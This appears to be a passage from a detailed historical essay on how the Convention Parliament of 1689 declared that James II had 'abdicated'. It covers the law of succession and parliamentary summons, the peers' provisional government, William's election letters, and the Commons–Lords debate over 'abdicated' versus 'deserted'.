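# The Convention Parliament of 1689 and the legal fiction of James II's abdication

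## English law on kings and parliaments in 1688, and how James II lost control

The Convention Parliament of 1689 was the English assembly that made William, Prince of Orange, and his wife Mary king and queen in place of Mary's father, James II. It first met on 22 January 1689 as a convention, an assembly of Lords and Commons that meets without a royal summons. James had fled to France a month before, but he had signed no resignation and still claimed to be king. The Convention nevertheless resolved that he had "abdicated", or given up the crown, and that the throne was vacant. It then passed an act declaring itself a parliament, and in 1690 its elected successor confirmed what it had done. Critics have long called the abdication a legal fiction, meaning a statement the law treats as true even though those who use it know or suspect it is false.

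The Convention's difficulties came from rules about who inherits the crown, who may summon a parliament, who makes law and whom subjects must obey. Lawyers in 1688 regarded all these rules as settled. Parliament had restated most of them after 1660, with the civil war and the execution of Charles I fresh in mind.

### Succession to the crown

The crown was hereditary and passed to the next heir the instant a reign ended, which lawyers called the demise of the crown. After James VI of Scotland succeeded Elizabeth I in 1603, Parliament acknowledged in the Succession Act of 1604, printed in the statute collection *James I*, that the crown had come to him "immediately" on her death and by "inherent birthright". Judges took the same view in the court of Star Chamber, in a case against a defendant named Carew. Legal History Miscellany's *Mystic Fictions and Lawless Fantasies* (2022) reproduces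 a court observer's account, in which the judges denied that there was an interregnum, or period without a monarch, between the death and the coronation, as "the ignorant" supposed.

The best-known statement of the doctrine is in Blackstone's *Commentaries upon the Laws of England*. Blackstone explained that the king never dies, because the right to the crown vests in the heir *eo instanti*, at that very instant. He wrote in the 1760s, long after the Revolution, but relied here on Sir Matthew Hale, a chief justice who died in 1676. The order of descent broadly followed the rules for inheriting land, with sons ahead of daughters and the eldest son first.

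Lawyers applied the rule even to the years when England was a republic. Charles II returned from exile in 1660, after eleven years in which England had no king in fact, but in law he had been king since the day of his father's execution in 1649. The first act of his restored government is therefore cited as a statute of the twelfth year of his reign.

Blackstone thought Parliament could change the order of descent, and pointed to a statute that settled the crown on Henry IV and his heirs. Between 1679 and 1681 the politicians who became known as Whigs tried to use this power to exclude James, then Duke of York and heir to his brother Charles II, because he was a Catholic. Their opponents, the Tories, defended hereditary right, and the attempt failed. Even on the Whig view, though, Parliament could use this power only together with a king.

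### Summoning a parliament

Only the monarch could call a parliament. He did so by sending sealed orders, called writs of summons, to each peer and to the sheriffs and other officers who ran elections. He could also dissolve a parliament when he chose. Scott (2025), in *The Baronial Context of the 1641 Triennial Act*, ranks no royal power above this one.

For twenty-three years, *The Triennial Act* of 1641 had provided a way to call a parliament without the king's order. If nearly three years passed without a parliament, the lord chancellor had to issue writs himself. If he failed, any twelve peers could meet at Westminster and issue them in the king's name under their own seals. If that failed too, the sheriffs were to hold elections without a writ, and if the sheriffs did nothing, the voters could hold them themselves. A sheriff who failed in this duty owed £1,000. Scott recounts that Charles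 I was appalled that "Sheriffs and Constables and I know not whom" might exercise his prerogative, but he assented under threat.

Charles II's Parliament repealed the Triennial Act of 1641 in 1664. The replacement, printed in the collection *Charles II*, kept the king's duty to hold a parliament every three years but removed the means of enforcing it. James's only parliament last did business on 20 November 1685. Counting from that day, and ignoring later meetings held only to postpone its next session, the 1641 rules would have required the chancellor to summon a parliament for 12 November 1688, a week after William landed. If the chancellor had refused, twelve peers could have summoned one for 21 January 1689. The Convention met on 22 January without any such statute to authorise it.

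### Making law

An act of parliament needed the consent of the king, the Lords and the Commons. During the civil war the two Houses had legislated by "ordinances" without Charles I, and the Restoration Parliament was determined to stop anyone from citing this as a precedent. The *Sedition Act 1661* made it an offence to assert, in speech or print, that either House or both had legislative power without the king. Offenders faced the penalties of praemunire, which were loss of property and imprisonment. The act also declared the wartime ordinances void from the outset. Its treason clause lasted only for Charles II's lifetime, but the clause on legislative power had no time limit and was still in force in 1689. An exception protected debate within the Houses of Parliament, but it was unclear how far this would protect members of an assembly that was not yet a parliament.

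Parliament also could not remove a king by force. In its 1660 act against those who had killed Charles I (text at British History Online), Parliament declared that neither peers, commons nor people had any "coercive power" over the persons of kings. In the Militia Act of 1661, it put all armed forces under the king's sole command and denied that the Houses could lawfully make war on him.

The one recent precedent for an irregular assembly was the body that recalled Charles II in 1660. It had also met without royal writs, and its first act declared it a true parliament, "notwithstanding any want of the king's majesty's writ". But the assembly already acknowledged Charles as king, and he was there to assent to the act, so the precedent showed only how to remedy a missing writ with a king's assent.

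### Allegiance

Office-holders and many others had sworn an oath of allegiance dating from 1606. The oath, as given in Berkley Center's *An Act for the Better Discovering and Repressing of Popish Recusants*, bound them to "his Majesty, his heirs and successors", and to the belief that neither the pope nor anyone else could release them from it. When a king died, they therefore owed allegiance to the next heir without swearing a new oath. Parliament did not abolish this oath and the related oath of supremacy until 1689, in an act available at British History Online.

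Under the Corporation Act of 1661, mayors, aldermen and other town officers swore that it was unlawful "upon any pretence whatsoever" to take arms against the king. The Act of Uniformity of 1662 required the same declaration from the clergy and schoolmasters. Many of the men whose cooperation any new government would need had therefore already declared resistance unlawful, with no exception for a bad king.

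The law gave James's opponents some support. In *Calvin's case*, decided in 1608, the judges described allegiance as a double and reciprocal bond, in which the subject owes the king obedience and the king owes the subject protection. One could argue from this that a king who withdrew his protection lost his claim to obedience, but the judges had not drawn that conclusion. They were deciding whether a child born in Scotland after 1603 could inherit land in England.

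### A king who neither dies nor resigns

If James had died in December 1688, his heir would have become king by law immediately, before anyone could meet to discuss the succession. A valid resignation would also have passed the crown to his heir. Blackstone held that when Richard II gave up the crown in 1399, the right to it passed to the next line of descent by blood, even though Henry IV had the army and took the throne.

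A king who went away set off neither process. He remained king, and his subjects were still bound by their oaths to him. Nobody could issue writs in his place, so no parliament could lawfully meet. No act could appoint a regent, alter the succession or release anyone from an oath without a parliament and the royal assent. The Houses could not legislate alone, because the act of 1661 denied them that power.

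Treating James's absence as death would not have helped William's supporters either, because under the ordinary rules of succession the crown would then have gone to James's infant son, who was also in France.

The rules were consistent with one another. They provided only for a king who was reigning or dead, and every lawful remedy for a defect in government required the king to take part.

### From James's accession to William's invasion

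James became king in February 1685 with wide support, although he was openly Catholic. He was 51, and his heirs were Mary and Anne, the Protestant daughters of his first marriage, so Catholic rule looked likely to be brief. He wanted to let Catholics hold office, but the Test Act of 1673 required office-holders to take communion in the Church of England and to reject the Catholic doctrine of the mass. A second act, in 1678, kept Catholics out of both Houses of Parliament, with an exemption for James.

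Parliament would not repeal these acts, so James used the dispensing power, a claimed right to excuse particular people from a statute. The judges upheld this power in 1686, after he had dismissed some judges who disagreed. He then suspended the religious penal laws for everybody by a Declaration of Indulgence, and in 1688 he ordered the clergy to read it in church. The Archbishop of Canterbury and six other bishops petitioned against the order. James prosecuted them for seditious libel, but a jury acquitted them on 30 June 1688. Meanwhile, his agents were replacing magistrates and town officers, hoping to secure a parliament that would vote for repeal.

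On 10 June the queen, Mary of Modena, gave birth to a son, James Francis Edward, Prince of Wales. Because he was male, he displaced his half-sister Mary as heir, and James now had a likely Catholic successor. Many Protestants believed the baby was an impostor whom courtiers had smuggled into the palace. There was no good evidence for this, but the story was useful to James's opponents.

Seven leading men, Whigs and Tories, wrote to William on the day of the bishops' acquittal and promised support if he landed with an army. William was the chief office-holder of the Dutch Republic and James's nephew, and had his own, more distant claim to the crown. He had a pressing reason to intervene, since he expected war with France and wanted England on the Dutch side. Signing the invitation was dangerous because the medieval law of treason still covered making war on the king, although the 1661 clause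 that expressly made it treason to incite a foreign invasion had lapsed when Charles II died.

William explained himself in a Declaration of Reasons, which British History Online's *Prince of Orange's declaration* gives in full. Gaspar Fagel, a senior Dutch official, wrote it and the clergyman Gilbert Burnet translated it into English, according to a library catalogue note on the work, listed under William III. It is a campaign document, but also largely a legal argument. William conceded that a king may pardon an offender, but argued that only king and Parliament together can repeal or suspend a law. He complained of purged judges, confiscated town charters, and an illegal church commission that had suspended the Bishop of London and expelled the fellows of Magdalen College, Oxford. He blamed all this on "evil Counsellors", which left James's title to the throne unchallenged.

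William's stated aim was "a free and lawful Parliament". He argued that James could not produce one, because the law disqualified the Catholic sheriffs and mayors who would certify the elections. He called for the boroughs to get their old charters back and for the writs to go to the proper officers. This parliament would also inquire into the birth of the Prince of Wales and the right of succession. William promised to accept its decisions and to send his foreign troops home once the country was settled.

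When James began to make concessions, William added a second declaration denying that he meant to conquer England. He wrote that his army was too small for that and that the English nobles with him would hardly join a conquest that voided their own titles and estates. Not everyone believed him. *The Prince of Orange his declaration*, a 1688 edition with hostile commentary, warned of civil war.

William's stated programme required James to stay, because a lawful parliament needed royal writs and only James could issue them. For a few weeks this looked possible. James nominally had more soldiers, but officers began to desert, including John Churchill, one of his senior commanders. Princess Anne also left the court. At the end of November James agreed to call a parliament. He then fled twice, and people soon disputed how freely he had done so.

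### Dates and timeline

England still used the Old Style calendar, which ran ten days behind the calendar used across much of the Continent. William dated his Declaration at The Hague on 10 October 1688, when it was 30 September in London. The English year also began on 25 March, so documents written in February 1689 carry the date 1688. Historians sometimes give both years, as in 15 February 1640/1 for the Triennial Act. Some sources also contain ordinary mistakes. The Commons Journal puts William's arrival in London on "Tuesday the Seventeenth" of December, but that Tuesday was the 18th. The dates below are Old Style, with the year beginning on 1 January.

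| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 November 1688 | William lands at Torbay in Devon. |
| 30 November | James proclaims a parliament for 15 January. |
| 11 December | First flight. James leaves London before dawn, having burned the unsent writs, and drops the Great Seal in the Thames. Local men stop him on the Kent coast. Peers in London set up an emergency government. |
| 16 December | James returns to London. |
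| 18 December | James goes to Rochester under Dutch guard, and William enters London. |
| 23 December | Second flight. James leaves Rochester for France. William invites men who sat in Charles II's House of Commons to advise him. |
| 26 December | These former members, meeting with representatives of the City of London, ask William to run the government and to send out letters for the election of a convention. |
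| 22 January 1689 | The Convention meets. |
| 28 January | The Commons resolve that James has abdicated and that the throne is vacant. |
| 6 February | The Lords agree. |
| 13 February | William and Mary accept the crown after hearing the Declaration of Rights. |
| 23 February | William assents to the act declaring the Convention a parliament. |
| 4 April | A separate convention in Scotland votes that James has forfeited the Scottish crown. |
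| 11 April | William and Mary's coronation takes place at Westminster. |
| 16 December | William assents to the Bill of Rights. |
| 6 February 1690 | William dissolves the Convention Parliament. |
| 20 March | A new parliament, elected on royal writs, meets. |
| April 1690 | The new parliament recognises William and Mary as king and queen and confirms the Convention's acts. |

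## Government by peers, and an election without royal writs

When James left London on 11 December 1688, nobody in the capital had legal power to govern in his place. He had appointed no deputy, and William's army was still a week away. Beddard's *Anti-Popery and the London Mob, 1688* describes indiscriminate looting and destruction in the days before William arrived.

### The peers at Guildhall

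The peers and bishops in London met that day at Guildhall, the seat of the City's government. Historians call the body they formed the provisional government. Its proceedings are known mainly from a manuscript in the British Library, which Beddard published in *A Kingdom without a king* (1988).

The Archbishop of Canterbury, William Sancroft, declined to preside, so the Earl of Rochester took the chair. The Marquess of Halifax replaced him the next day, according to Archontology's *England*, which draws on Beddard's edition. Littleton (2012), in *The first meeting of the 'Provisional Government'*, puts Halifax in the chair from the start. This is probably a mistake, because Halifax's name is missing from the declaration the peers signed on 11 December but heads the lay signatures on their order of the 12th.

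Two archbishops, five bishops and 22 lay peers signed the declaration, which Distant Reader's *The Declaration of the Lords Spiritual and Temporal* gives in full. They wrote that they had been content to wait for the parliament James had called but, as he had now withdrawn, they would apply to William and help him obtain "such a Parliament with all speed". Meanwhile, they would keep the peace in London and Westminster, disarm Catholics and detain Catholic priests. They did not offer William the government or the crown, and they still referred to James as "His Majesty". The official newspaper printed the text, as The Gazette's *The Declaration of the Lords Spiritual and Temporal* shows.

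The peers then began to govern. They ordered the Earl of Feversham, who commanded James's army, and Lord Dartmouth, who commanded the fleet, not to fight William's forces. On 12 December they moved to the council chamber at Whitehall, where some privy councillors joined them. They told the lieutenant of the Tower of London which prisoners to release and which to hold. At three in the morning on the 13th, nine peers met to deal with a panic about Irish Catholic soldiers supposedly marching on London.

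The peers intended these orders as "legal commands", a phrase Archontology takes from Beddard's edition. Littleton quotes their justification that the peerage had an authority second only to the crown's, "kneaded" into "the very essence and fundamental constitution of our laws".

No statute gave the peers power to govern. They were hereditary advisers to the king, and they formed one House of Parliament when he summoned them. Neither role allowed them to command an admiral or open a prison. The privy councillors could not supply that authority either, since they too were the king's advisers. The best precedent came from the fifteenth century, when the Lords had governed for Henry VI during his childhood and again during his illness. Lawyers disagreed about whether even that had been legal, and Henry, unlike James, had not left the country.

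Eagles (2020) notes in *Taking back control of a 'disordered and distracted nation'* that some of the peers refused to meet in the House of Lords chamber because they thought it was not a proper place for such an irregular gathering.

### James's return

On 13 December the peers learned that local men had stopped James at Faversham in Kent. After some debate they sent three of his courtiers to bring him back. One of them, the Earl of Ailesbury, who had signed the Guildhall declaration, found him unshaven and thought he looked like Charles I at his trial.

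The provisional government stopped work on the afternoon of 15 December, the day before James reached Whitehall. The peers considered the emergency over, and they had claimed a power to act only while the king was absent. Because they stood aside when he came back, it was later awkward to date the end of his reign to his first flight.

James was king again for two days, at least nominally. Francis Turner, Bishop of Ely, saw him with other bishops on the 17th and came away hopeful that James would compromise and keep his throne. The same day a dozen peers debated what to do with him. Lord Delamer wanted to send him to the Tower. The Duke of Grafton and John Churchill, who had deserted James for William, opposed this, but everyone agreed that James should not go to one of his own houses.

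William sent Halifax, Delamer and the Earl of Shrewsbury to tell James that it would be "convenient" for him to leave Whitehall for Ham House, outside London. James went to Rochester instead, and escaped from there on the 23rd.

### The peers meet again

On 21 December, while James was still at Rochester, William called the peers and bishops to St James's Palace and asked their advice on how to obtain a free parliament. They met again on the 22nd, 24th and 25th in the House of Lords, which they had avoided ten days earlier. They now usually described themselves as the Lords "assembled in this extraordinary conjuncture".

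The peers' legal position had not improved. At Guildhall they had at least assembled on their own initiative, as the king's natural advisers. They now met at the request of a foreign prince with an army, while the king was still in England and had not asked for their advice.

During these meetings the Earl of Nottingham proposed restoring James on conditions, and Sancroft favoured the idea. It was the strongest proposal in law that anyone made that month, because a restored James could have issued writs and assented to the resulting parliament's acts. But he had just fled for a second time, and peers who had joined William had good reason to fear his return. The majority rejected the plan. It came up among the peers, who finished their advice to William on 25 December, although some later summaries connect it with the meeting of former members of the Commons the next day.

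The peers gave that advice in two addresses, which all those present signed on Christmas Day. Distant Reader's *The Lords Spiritual and Temporal, Assembled at the House of Lords, Westminster* prints both. In the first, the peers asked William to take over civil and military affairs and the public revenue, and to give particular attention to Ireland, until a convention met on 22 January. In the second, they asked him to send out letters for the convention's election.

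The peers could have tried to summon the assembly themselves, as the Triennial Act of 1641 had allowed before its repeal. No statute had ever authorised the method they chose, although the Convention of 1660 had also met without royal writs.

### Former members of the Commons

William did not want to rely on the Lords alone, so on 23 December he invited everyone who had sat in the Commons in any of Charles II's parliaments to meet him on the 26th, along with the Lord Mayor, the aldermen and fifty members of the City's common council. The MP Anchitell Grey describes the order in *Debates in 1688*. The invitation went well beyond the members of the parliament that met at Oxford in 1681, though some accounts say that William recalled only them. In early December an anonymous adviser had suggested something close to that narrower recall to Halifax, arguing that the Oxford Parliament was the last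 one freely elected and that Charles had dissolved it illegally.

It left out anyone who had sat only in James's parliament of 1685, although those members had been elected most recently. Their elections had a bad reputation because Charles and James had replaced the charters of many boroughs, which gave the crown influence over the officers who certified the results. A writer quoted in *History of England, Part II* complained that the new charters let corporations "make what returns of members they pleased". Tories won well over 400 of the 513 seats. William had listed the remodelled charters among his grievances in the Declaration of Reasons, so he could hardly treat a House elected under them as representing the nation.

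The choice also had a political advantage, because Charles's last three parliaments had included many men who had voted to exclude James from the throne. But it made no legal difference. A member's authority ended when the king dissolved his parliament, so the men of 1681 had no more right to speak for their old constituencies than the men of 1685. The City's representatives could speak only for London.

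The former members and the City men met William at St James's on 26 December. He told them they could divide into separate groups if there were too many of them. Instead they went together to the House of Commons and put Henry Powle, an experienced parliamentarian, in the chair. They also signed the Association, a pledge of support that William's followers had drawn up at Exeter.

Their address, in British History Online's *House of Commons Journal Volume 10*, closely resembled the peers' address. They thanked William for rescuing them from "Popery and Slavery" and asked him to take over the administration and send letters for an election. They accurately described themselves as men "who have served as Members" under Charles II. Like the peers, they called the coming assembly a convention rather than a parliament.

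The former members' committee thought that ten days' notice of the elections was too long and that messengers could not easily reach every parish. The meeting cut the notice to five days in the counties and three in the boroughs, and dropped the peers' plan to announce the county elections in church. William adopted the meeting's version.

### William's interim government

Powle presented the address on 27 December, and William replied to both groups the next day. He agreed to secure the peace "as far as I am able" until the convention met, to manage the revenue, to protect the Protestant interest in Ireland and to send out the letters.

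From 28 December William therefore ran the government without being king, regent or the king's appointed deputy. He could cite the advice of two unusually weighty groups, but neither had held any executive power to pass on to him. The revenue illustrated the difficulty, since the parliament of 1685 had voted James an income for life and no parliament had authorised anyone else to spend it. In practice William had the only effective army in the country, and most officials went on working.

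Whatever authority William had was also temporary, because both groups had asked him to act only until 22 January, the day the Convention was to meet.

### How the letters differed from writs

William's circular letter is dated 29 December. Archontology calls the documents he signed that day writs, but the text, which British History Online gives in the Commons Journal for 28 December, is plainly not a writ.

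| | Royal writ | William's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Issued by | The king, under the Great Seal | The Prince of Orange, over his own signature |
| Authority cited | The king's command | The advice of the peers, the former members and the City |
| Sent to, for counties | The sheriff | The coroners or, failing them, the clerk of the peace |
| Sent to, for most boroughs | The sheriff, who passed the order on | The chief magistrate |
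| Results returned to | Chancery | The Clerk of the Crown in Chancery |

William could not have issued writs even if he had wanted to claim the power, because the Great Seal was in the Thames and a writ was a command from a king. His letter was closer to a request. He wrote that he was "heartily desiring" the goals of his Declaration, and he told the officers to act "truly and uprightly" on the advice he had received. An officer could be punished for ignoring a royal writ, but it is hard to see what offence he would have committed by ignoring William's letter.

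The choice of coroners followed from William's objection to Catholic sheriffs in his Declaration. The king appointed the sheriffs, but the county freeholders elected the coroners, whose main work was investigating sudden deaths. Coroners already stood in for a sheriff in lawsuits where he had a personal interest, which was a rough legal analogy for their role in the election.

In the boroughs, the letters went to whoever had the right to certify elections under the town's custom "before the Seizure or Surrender of Charters" in Charles II's reign. William in effect set aside the new charters on his own authority.

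The Cinque Ports, a group of privileged coastal towns, normally received their orders through a Lord Warden. James, while detained at Faversham, had named the Earl of Winchilsea to this post. The gentlemen of Kent asked Winchilsea not to use the title until he had a formal patent, which never came (Plumb, *The Elections To The Convention Parliament Of 1689*, 1937). William's letters went straight to the magistrates of each port.

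In other respects William kept as close to normal practice as he could. He asked each place for its usual number of members, and the same Chancery official collected the results. But he allowed only 24 days before the Convention was to meet, whereas James's proclamation of 30 November, listed in Grub Street Project's *By the King, a proclamation for the speedy calling of a Parliament*, had allowed 46 days before his parliament was to meet on 15 January.

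### Who voted

William asked that only people entitled to vote by ancient law and custom should do so. In the counties this meant men with freehold land worth at least forty shillings a year. In some boroughs most householders could vote, and in others only members of the corporation could.

This raised a difficulty that did not arise in an ordinary election. The law could restrict who voted for a parliament, which was one part of an existing government, but the Convention was going to decide who should govern. If the right to decide this had returned to the people, it was not obvious why only the usual voters should exercise it. Someone made this objection in the Commons on 28 January, arguing that the House represented less than a quarter of the nation once women, children and men without enough land were counted. The lawyer Sir George Treby replied that members represented "the valuable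 part, and those that deserve a share in the Government", but he did not explain who had given that part the right to act for everyone else. The exchange appears in Grey's *Debates in 1689*.

### A free election?

Rival candidates went to a vote in only nine counties and 41 boroughs, out of about 270 constituencies. Uncontested seats were not unusual, since local landowners often agreed on the members in advance. There had been 72 contests in 1685.

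Sir Henry Capel told the Commons on 22 January that there had not been a better election for a long time, because the lord-lieutenants, the crown's chief agents in the counties, had not used force. Later historians often agreed, but Plumb thought they relied too heavily on praise from one contemporary writer, Edmund Bohun, and on an order of 5 January that withdrew troops from towns where elections were due. He thought the order also served William's interests, because many of the soldiers had belonged to James's army and had little liking for William or his supporters.

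The old charters also caused trouble where people disagreed about a borough's ancient constitution. Some towns had two corporations, each claiming to be lawful and ready to return its own members. Plumb found examples in several counties, especially Suffolk. The dispute at Dunwich lasted until 1698.

When the Convention opened, members received election petitions from at least a dozen places. The Taunton petitioners alleged riots. In Essex a defeated candidate accused the coroners, who had replaced the sheriffs as the officers in charge, of misconduct. At Salisbury, a popular vote had chosen two religious dissenters, David Thomas and Samuel Eyre, over the city council's candidates. Both men had sat on the council that James's agents had packed the year before. They took their case to the Commons and lost, as British History Online's *Parliamentary history* recounts.

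These complaints could have followed any election of the period. There was no systematic attempt to choose the members from above, of the kind James had been planning. Plumb could not confirm a claim that William had recommended two candidates at Rochester.

### The members

The English and Welsh constituencies had 513 seats. One modern count, based on how members voted later, identifies 174 Whigs, 151 Tories and about 190 men with no clear allegiance. Older estimates give the Whigs a larger lead, partly because they assign nearly everyone to a party. Neither side could be sure of a majority without the uncommitted members.

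Local patrons still had considerable influence. Francis Gwyn, former secretary to the provisional government, sat for Christchurch, a borough controlled by the Earl of Clarendon. William Harbord, who would speak strongly against letting James return, won seats in three boroughs and had to choose one. But patrons did not always get their way. John Wildman, whose father was a well-known republican, was elected at Wootton Bassett, where the Tory Earl of Rochester had the main influence. Whatever its legal defects, the election did not exclude James's former servants. At least two men whom his ministers had recommended in the autumn, Thomas Done and Sir Robert Holmes, also won seats.

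### The Convention opens

The Commons met at about nine in the morning on 22 January and, according to the Journal for that day at British History Online, followed the ordinary forms closely. They chose Powle as Speaker, he made the customary excuse that he was unworthy, and they placed the mace on the table. The Clerk of the Crown delivered the book of returns, and the members answered to their names.

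William sent a letter calling the assembly a "full and free Representative of the Nation" and urging it to act quickly, because the Dutch needed their troops back. The Commons noticed that his authority to govern expired that day, and both Houses asked him to continue, this time "till further Application shall be made", with no fixed end date. The request came from an elected assembly, but that assembly existed only because William had sent out the letters summoning it.

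The lack of royal writs caused practical problems almost immediately. Some of William's letters had gone astray, and several counties still had no members. Other seats were already vacant, one of them because a member had inherited a peerage. Ordinarily the Speaker would have sent a warrant to the lord chancellor, who would have issued a new writ, but Richard Hampden pointed out that the proper officer now had no seal. Members discussed whether William or the Speaker should write to the coroner instead. Sir Thomas Clarges preferred the Speaker, and described the Convention as "a resemblance of a Parliament". The House asked William to replace the letters that had gone astray, but postponed deciding how to fill the other vacancies.

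British History Online's *King James' Parliament* summarises a letter James wrote from France at about this time, in which he offered to refer every dispute to a parliament "legally call'd" and to pardon all but a few of his opponents. The Commons refused to open the letter when they learned who had sent it.

Capel had already remarked that "now we have no King, we are a full House", though neither House had yet voted on whether England still had a king. Clarges wanted to wait for the missing members before debating such a large question. The Commons agreed to consider the state of the nation on Monday 28 January.

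## The claim that James had abdicated

On 28 January the Commons went into a committee of the whole House, where members could speak more than once. By the end of the day they had agreed on a one-sentence resolution that James had "abdicated". They wanted to establish that he was no longer king, but they could not easily say that anyone had removed him, since the act of 1660 against Charles I's killers had ruled that out. The two Houses argued about the word for the next nine days.

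### The resolution

According to the official wording on British History Online, the Commons accused James of trying to subvert the constitution "by breaking the Original Contract between King and People", violating the fundamental laws on the advice of "Jesuits, and other wicked Persons", and withdrawing from the kingdom. The House concluded that he "has abdicated the Government" and that the throne was therefore vacant.

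The wording leaves unclear which accusation amounted to the abdication. All three are phrased as participles ("having endeavoured", "having violated", "having withdrawn"), which can give the cause of what follows or merely something that happened earlier. The drafters put "thereby" before "vacant" but nothing similar before "abdicated". Members who thought James had given up the crown by leaving could therefore read the first two accusations as background, while those who thought he had lost it by misgovernment could treat his departure as the last piece of evidence.

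Two motions earlier in the day relied on James's departure alone. Gilbert Dolben, a Tory lawyer, wanted the House to call it a "voluntary Demise". Sir William Williams wanted the House to say that James had deprived England of the exercise of kingship "by withdrawing himself". Many members, however, wanted to condemn his reign as well.

### Why members voted for it

The speeches in Grey show how far apart the members were. Dolben argued from the ordinary law of demise that a king could demise by laying down the government as well as by dying. James had taken away the Great Seal, so Chancery could issue no writs to begin lawsuits, the Court of Common Pleas could take no new cases, and the law had stopped working. Dolben's main precedent was Edward IV, who fled overseas in 1470 when the Earl of Warwick advanced on him. According to Dolben, the judges had treated that flight as a demise. The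 precedent was awkward because Edward returned the next year and ruled until his death. Dolben answered that Edward had recovered the throne by the sword and not by law.

Henry Pollexfen, a Whig lawyer, saw a more serious problem. On a demise the crown passes at once to the heir, so if James's departure was a demise, he asked, "what do you here?" England would already have a new king or queen, and the Convention would have nothing to decide. Pollexfen also doubted that James had left freely. The king had retreated from Salisbury before a stronger army, and Pollexfen asked whether members would call that "a voluntary driving away". Using the word "abdicated" resolved the first objection, because English law attached no automatic descent to it, but not the second.

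Other members cared more about how James had ruled. Sir Robert Howard said that government rested on an agreement with the people, and that a king "can forfeit, if he break that pact". Sir Richard Temple argued that James could not govern under the laws against Catholicism because he believed himself bound in conscience to break them. Sir John Maynard, a very senior lawyer, told the House that it need not ask whether it could depose the king, only "whether the King has not deposed himself".

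John Somers, a Whig barrister new to the Commons, compared James to Sigismund, the elected king of Poland, who had also inherited Sweden. Sigismund brought Jesuits to Sweden, promised a parliament and then left for Poland before it met, and the Swedes gave their throne to someone else. Somers thought James's case was worse because Sigismund had at least gone to his other kingdom, whereas James had put himself in the hands of the king of France. The example was risky because the Swedish estates had in fact deposed Sigismund.

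Sir Robert Sawyer, a former attorney-general, agreed that James's departure was an abdication but rejected Howard's idea that power had returned to the people. If it had, he said, neither the Lords nor a House elected by a minority of the people had any right to decide what came next. Heneage Finch, a former solicitor-general, had wider doubts. He thought a renunciation had to be "voluntary and public", and that a king who governed badly could lose only his personal exercise of power. He preferred a regent for the rest of James's life.

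Some members did not want the issue put too precisely. Sir Christopher Musgrave asked the lawyers whether the House could depose a king. William Harbord replied that the question might lead to calling James back, "and then we are all ruined". Thomas Wharton found "abdication" a hard word but did not mind which account the House adopted, so long as James stayed away. Sir George Treby said of the vacant throne, "We found it so, we have not made it so."

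### "Deserted" instead of "abdicated"

The Lords received the Commons' resolution on 29 January. *House of Lords Journal Volume 14* records that they first considered a regency in James's name and voted it down. The next day they went through the resolution clause by clause. According to the journal, they accepted all three accusations without amendment, including the breach of the original contract. They then replaced "abdicated" with "deserted", and later struck out the clause declaring the throne vacant.

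Replacing "abdicated" with "deserted" tied the conclusion to James's departure. The Commons objected on 4 February, in reasons that British History Online gives in full, that "deserted" "respects only the withdrawing", while "abdicated" "respects the Whole". This committed them to the view that James's misgovernment was part of the abdication, but they still did not say whether misgovernment alone would have been enough. If it was, James had stopped being king while he was still at Whitehall, and nobody was willing to give a date.

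The Lords replied on 5 February that "abdicated" was unknown to the common law and open to doubtful interpretations. In the civil law, the Roman-based law used on much of the Continent, it usually meant a voluntary and express renunciation, and James had made none. Spokesmen for the two Houses met on 6 February in the Painted Chamber at Westminster to argue the matter. Their speeches appeared in print in 1695 as *The Debate at Large*.

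Somers spoke first on the word "abdicated". He pointed out that "deserted" had no fixed meaning in the common law either, so the Lords' first reason counted equally against their own amendment. He then defined abdicating as entirely renouncing a thing or person, whether in words, in writing, or by acts "Inconsistent with the Holding, or Retaining of the Thing". For support, he cited Hugo Grotius, the Dutch jurist whose *On the Law of War and Peace* both sides respected, as well as commentaries and dictionaries of Roman law.

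| Authority | Example | Point for the Commons |
|---|---|---|
| Grotius | An heir can refuse an inheritance by conduct. | Renunciation needs no words. |
| Brisson | A free man who sells himself gives up his free status. | An act incompatible with a status ends it. |
| Budé | A magistrate who leaves office in any manner has abdicated it. | No set form is needed. |
| Grotius, in another passage | To abdicate is to treat a thing as abandoned. | There is no right to return. |
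| Bartolus | An owner who deserts land can reclaim it within two years, but one who abandons it cannot. | "Deserted" is too weak. |

Somers added that a soldier who deserts, or a clergyman who deserts his parish, is not only free to return but obliged to. The Lords had said they were willing to keep James out, but they could not justly do so if he had merely deserted.

This was a good answer on "deserted". The case for "abdicated" was weaker, because most of Somers's examples involve someone giving up a thing he wants to be rid of. An heir who refuses an inheritance does not want it, whereas James had been trying to enlarge his power. The man who sells himself is a closer parallel, because he loses his freedom whatever he hopes. But a king who legally loses his crown through wrongful acts, regardless of his wishes, has forfeited it. The Scottish convention soon said openly that James had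 forfeited the crown. The English Commons wanted the same result without having to show who had the right to declare a forfeiture.

### Renunciation by conduct

Sir John Holt, another lawyer for the Commons, tried to close this gap with the law of trusts. He began with an English dictionary by John Minsheu, which defined "abdicate" as "renounce". He accepted the Lords' point that abdication was a voluntary and express act, and admitted that he knew of no formal deed by James. But he argued that government was a trust, and that anyone who acted against a trust renounced it. He held that constantly doing the opposite of what the trust required declared this renunciation as clearly as any document.

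The Earl of Nottingham answered him. Nottingham's father, a former lord chancellor, had done much to shape the law of trusts, and the son knew the subject. Nottingham agreed that a trustee who acted against his trust had violated it and must make good the loss "out of his own Estate", but he denied that such a person was "no longer a Trustee".

Nottingham's answer was better as a statement of private law. A trustee who misused a family's money was still the trustee, so he remained answerable for it. A court could remove him, but no English court could remove a king. The comparison helped the Commons explain why James deserved to lose the throne, but it did not show that he had resigned.

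Treby asked the Lords to imagine James telling both Houses that he had inherited a monarchy limited by law, in which he could neither make laws without Parliament nor suspend them. James would then say "this Part of the Contract I am weary of", and add that he would not keep to it and that his religion obliged him to break it. Treby said everyone would call that a renunciation of his legal title. He argued that James's actions had shown as much as these words or more, so he had renounced the crown just as plainly.

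In reply, Nottingham accepted that a king could renounce the crown implicitly through his acts, and that one who acted "wholly contrary to Law" and subverted the constitution had done so just as much as one who announced it. But he thought ordinary breaches of the law must not count, because every illegal act would then become the king's own, and Parliament could no longer punish ministers under the maxim that the king can do no wrong. He also noted that in the two main precedents, Edward II in 1327 and Richard II in 1399 had expressly and solemnly renounced the crown, and Parliament had then confirmed their renunciations.

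Treby agreed about ordinary breaches. But he said that James had attacked "the whole Constitution", and that subjects had no ordinary remedy when they had to appeal to the offender himself. He cited the lawsuits against borough charters, though most of these had begun under Charles II, and nobody was suggesting that Charles had abdicated.

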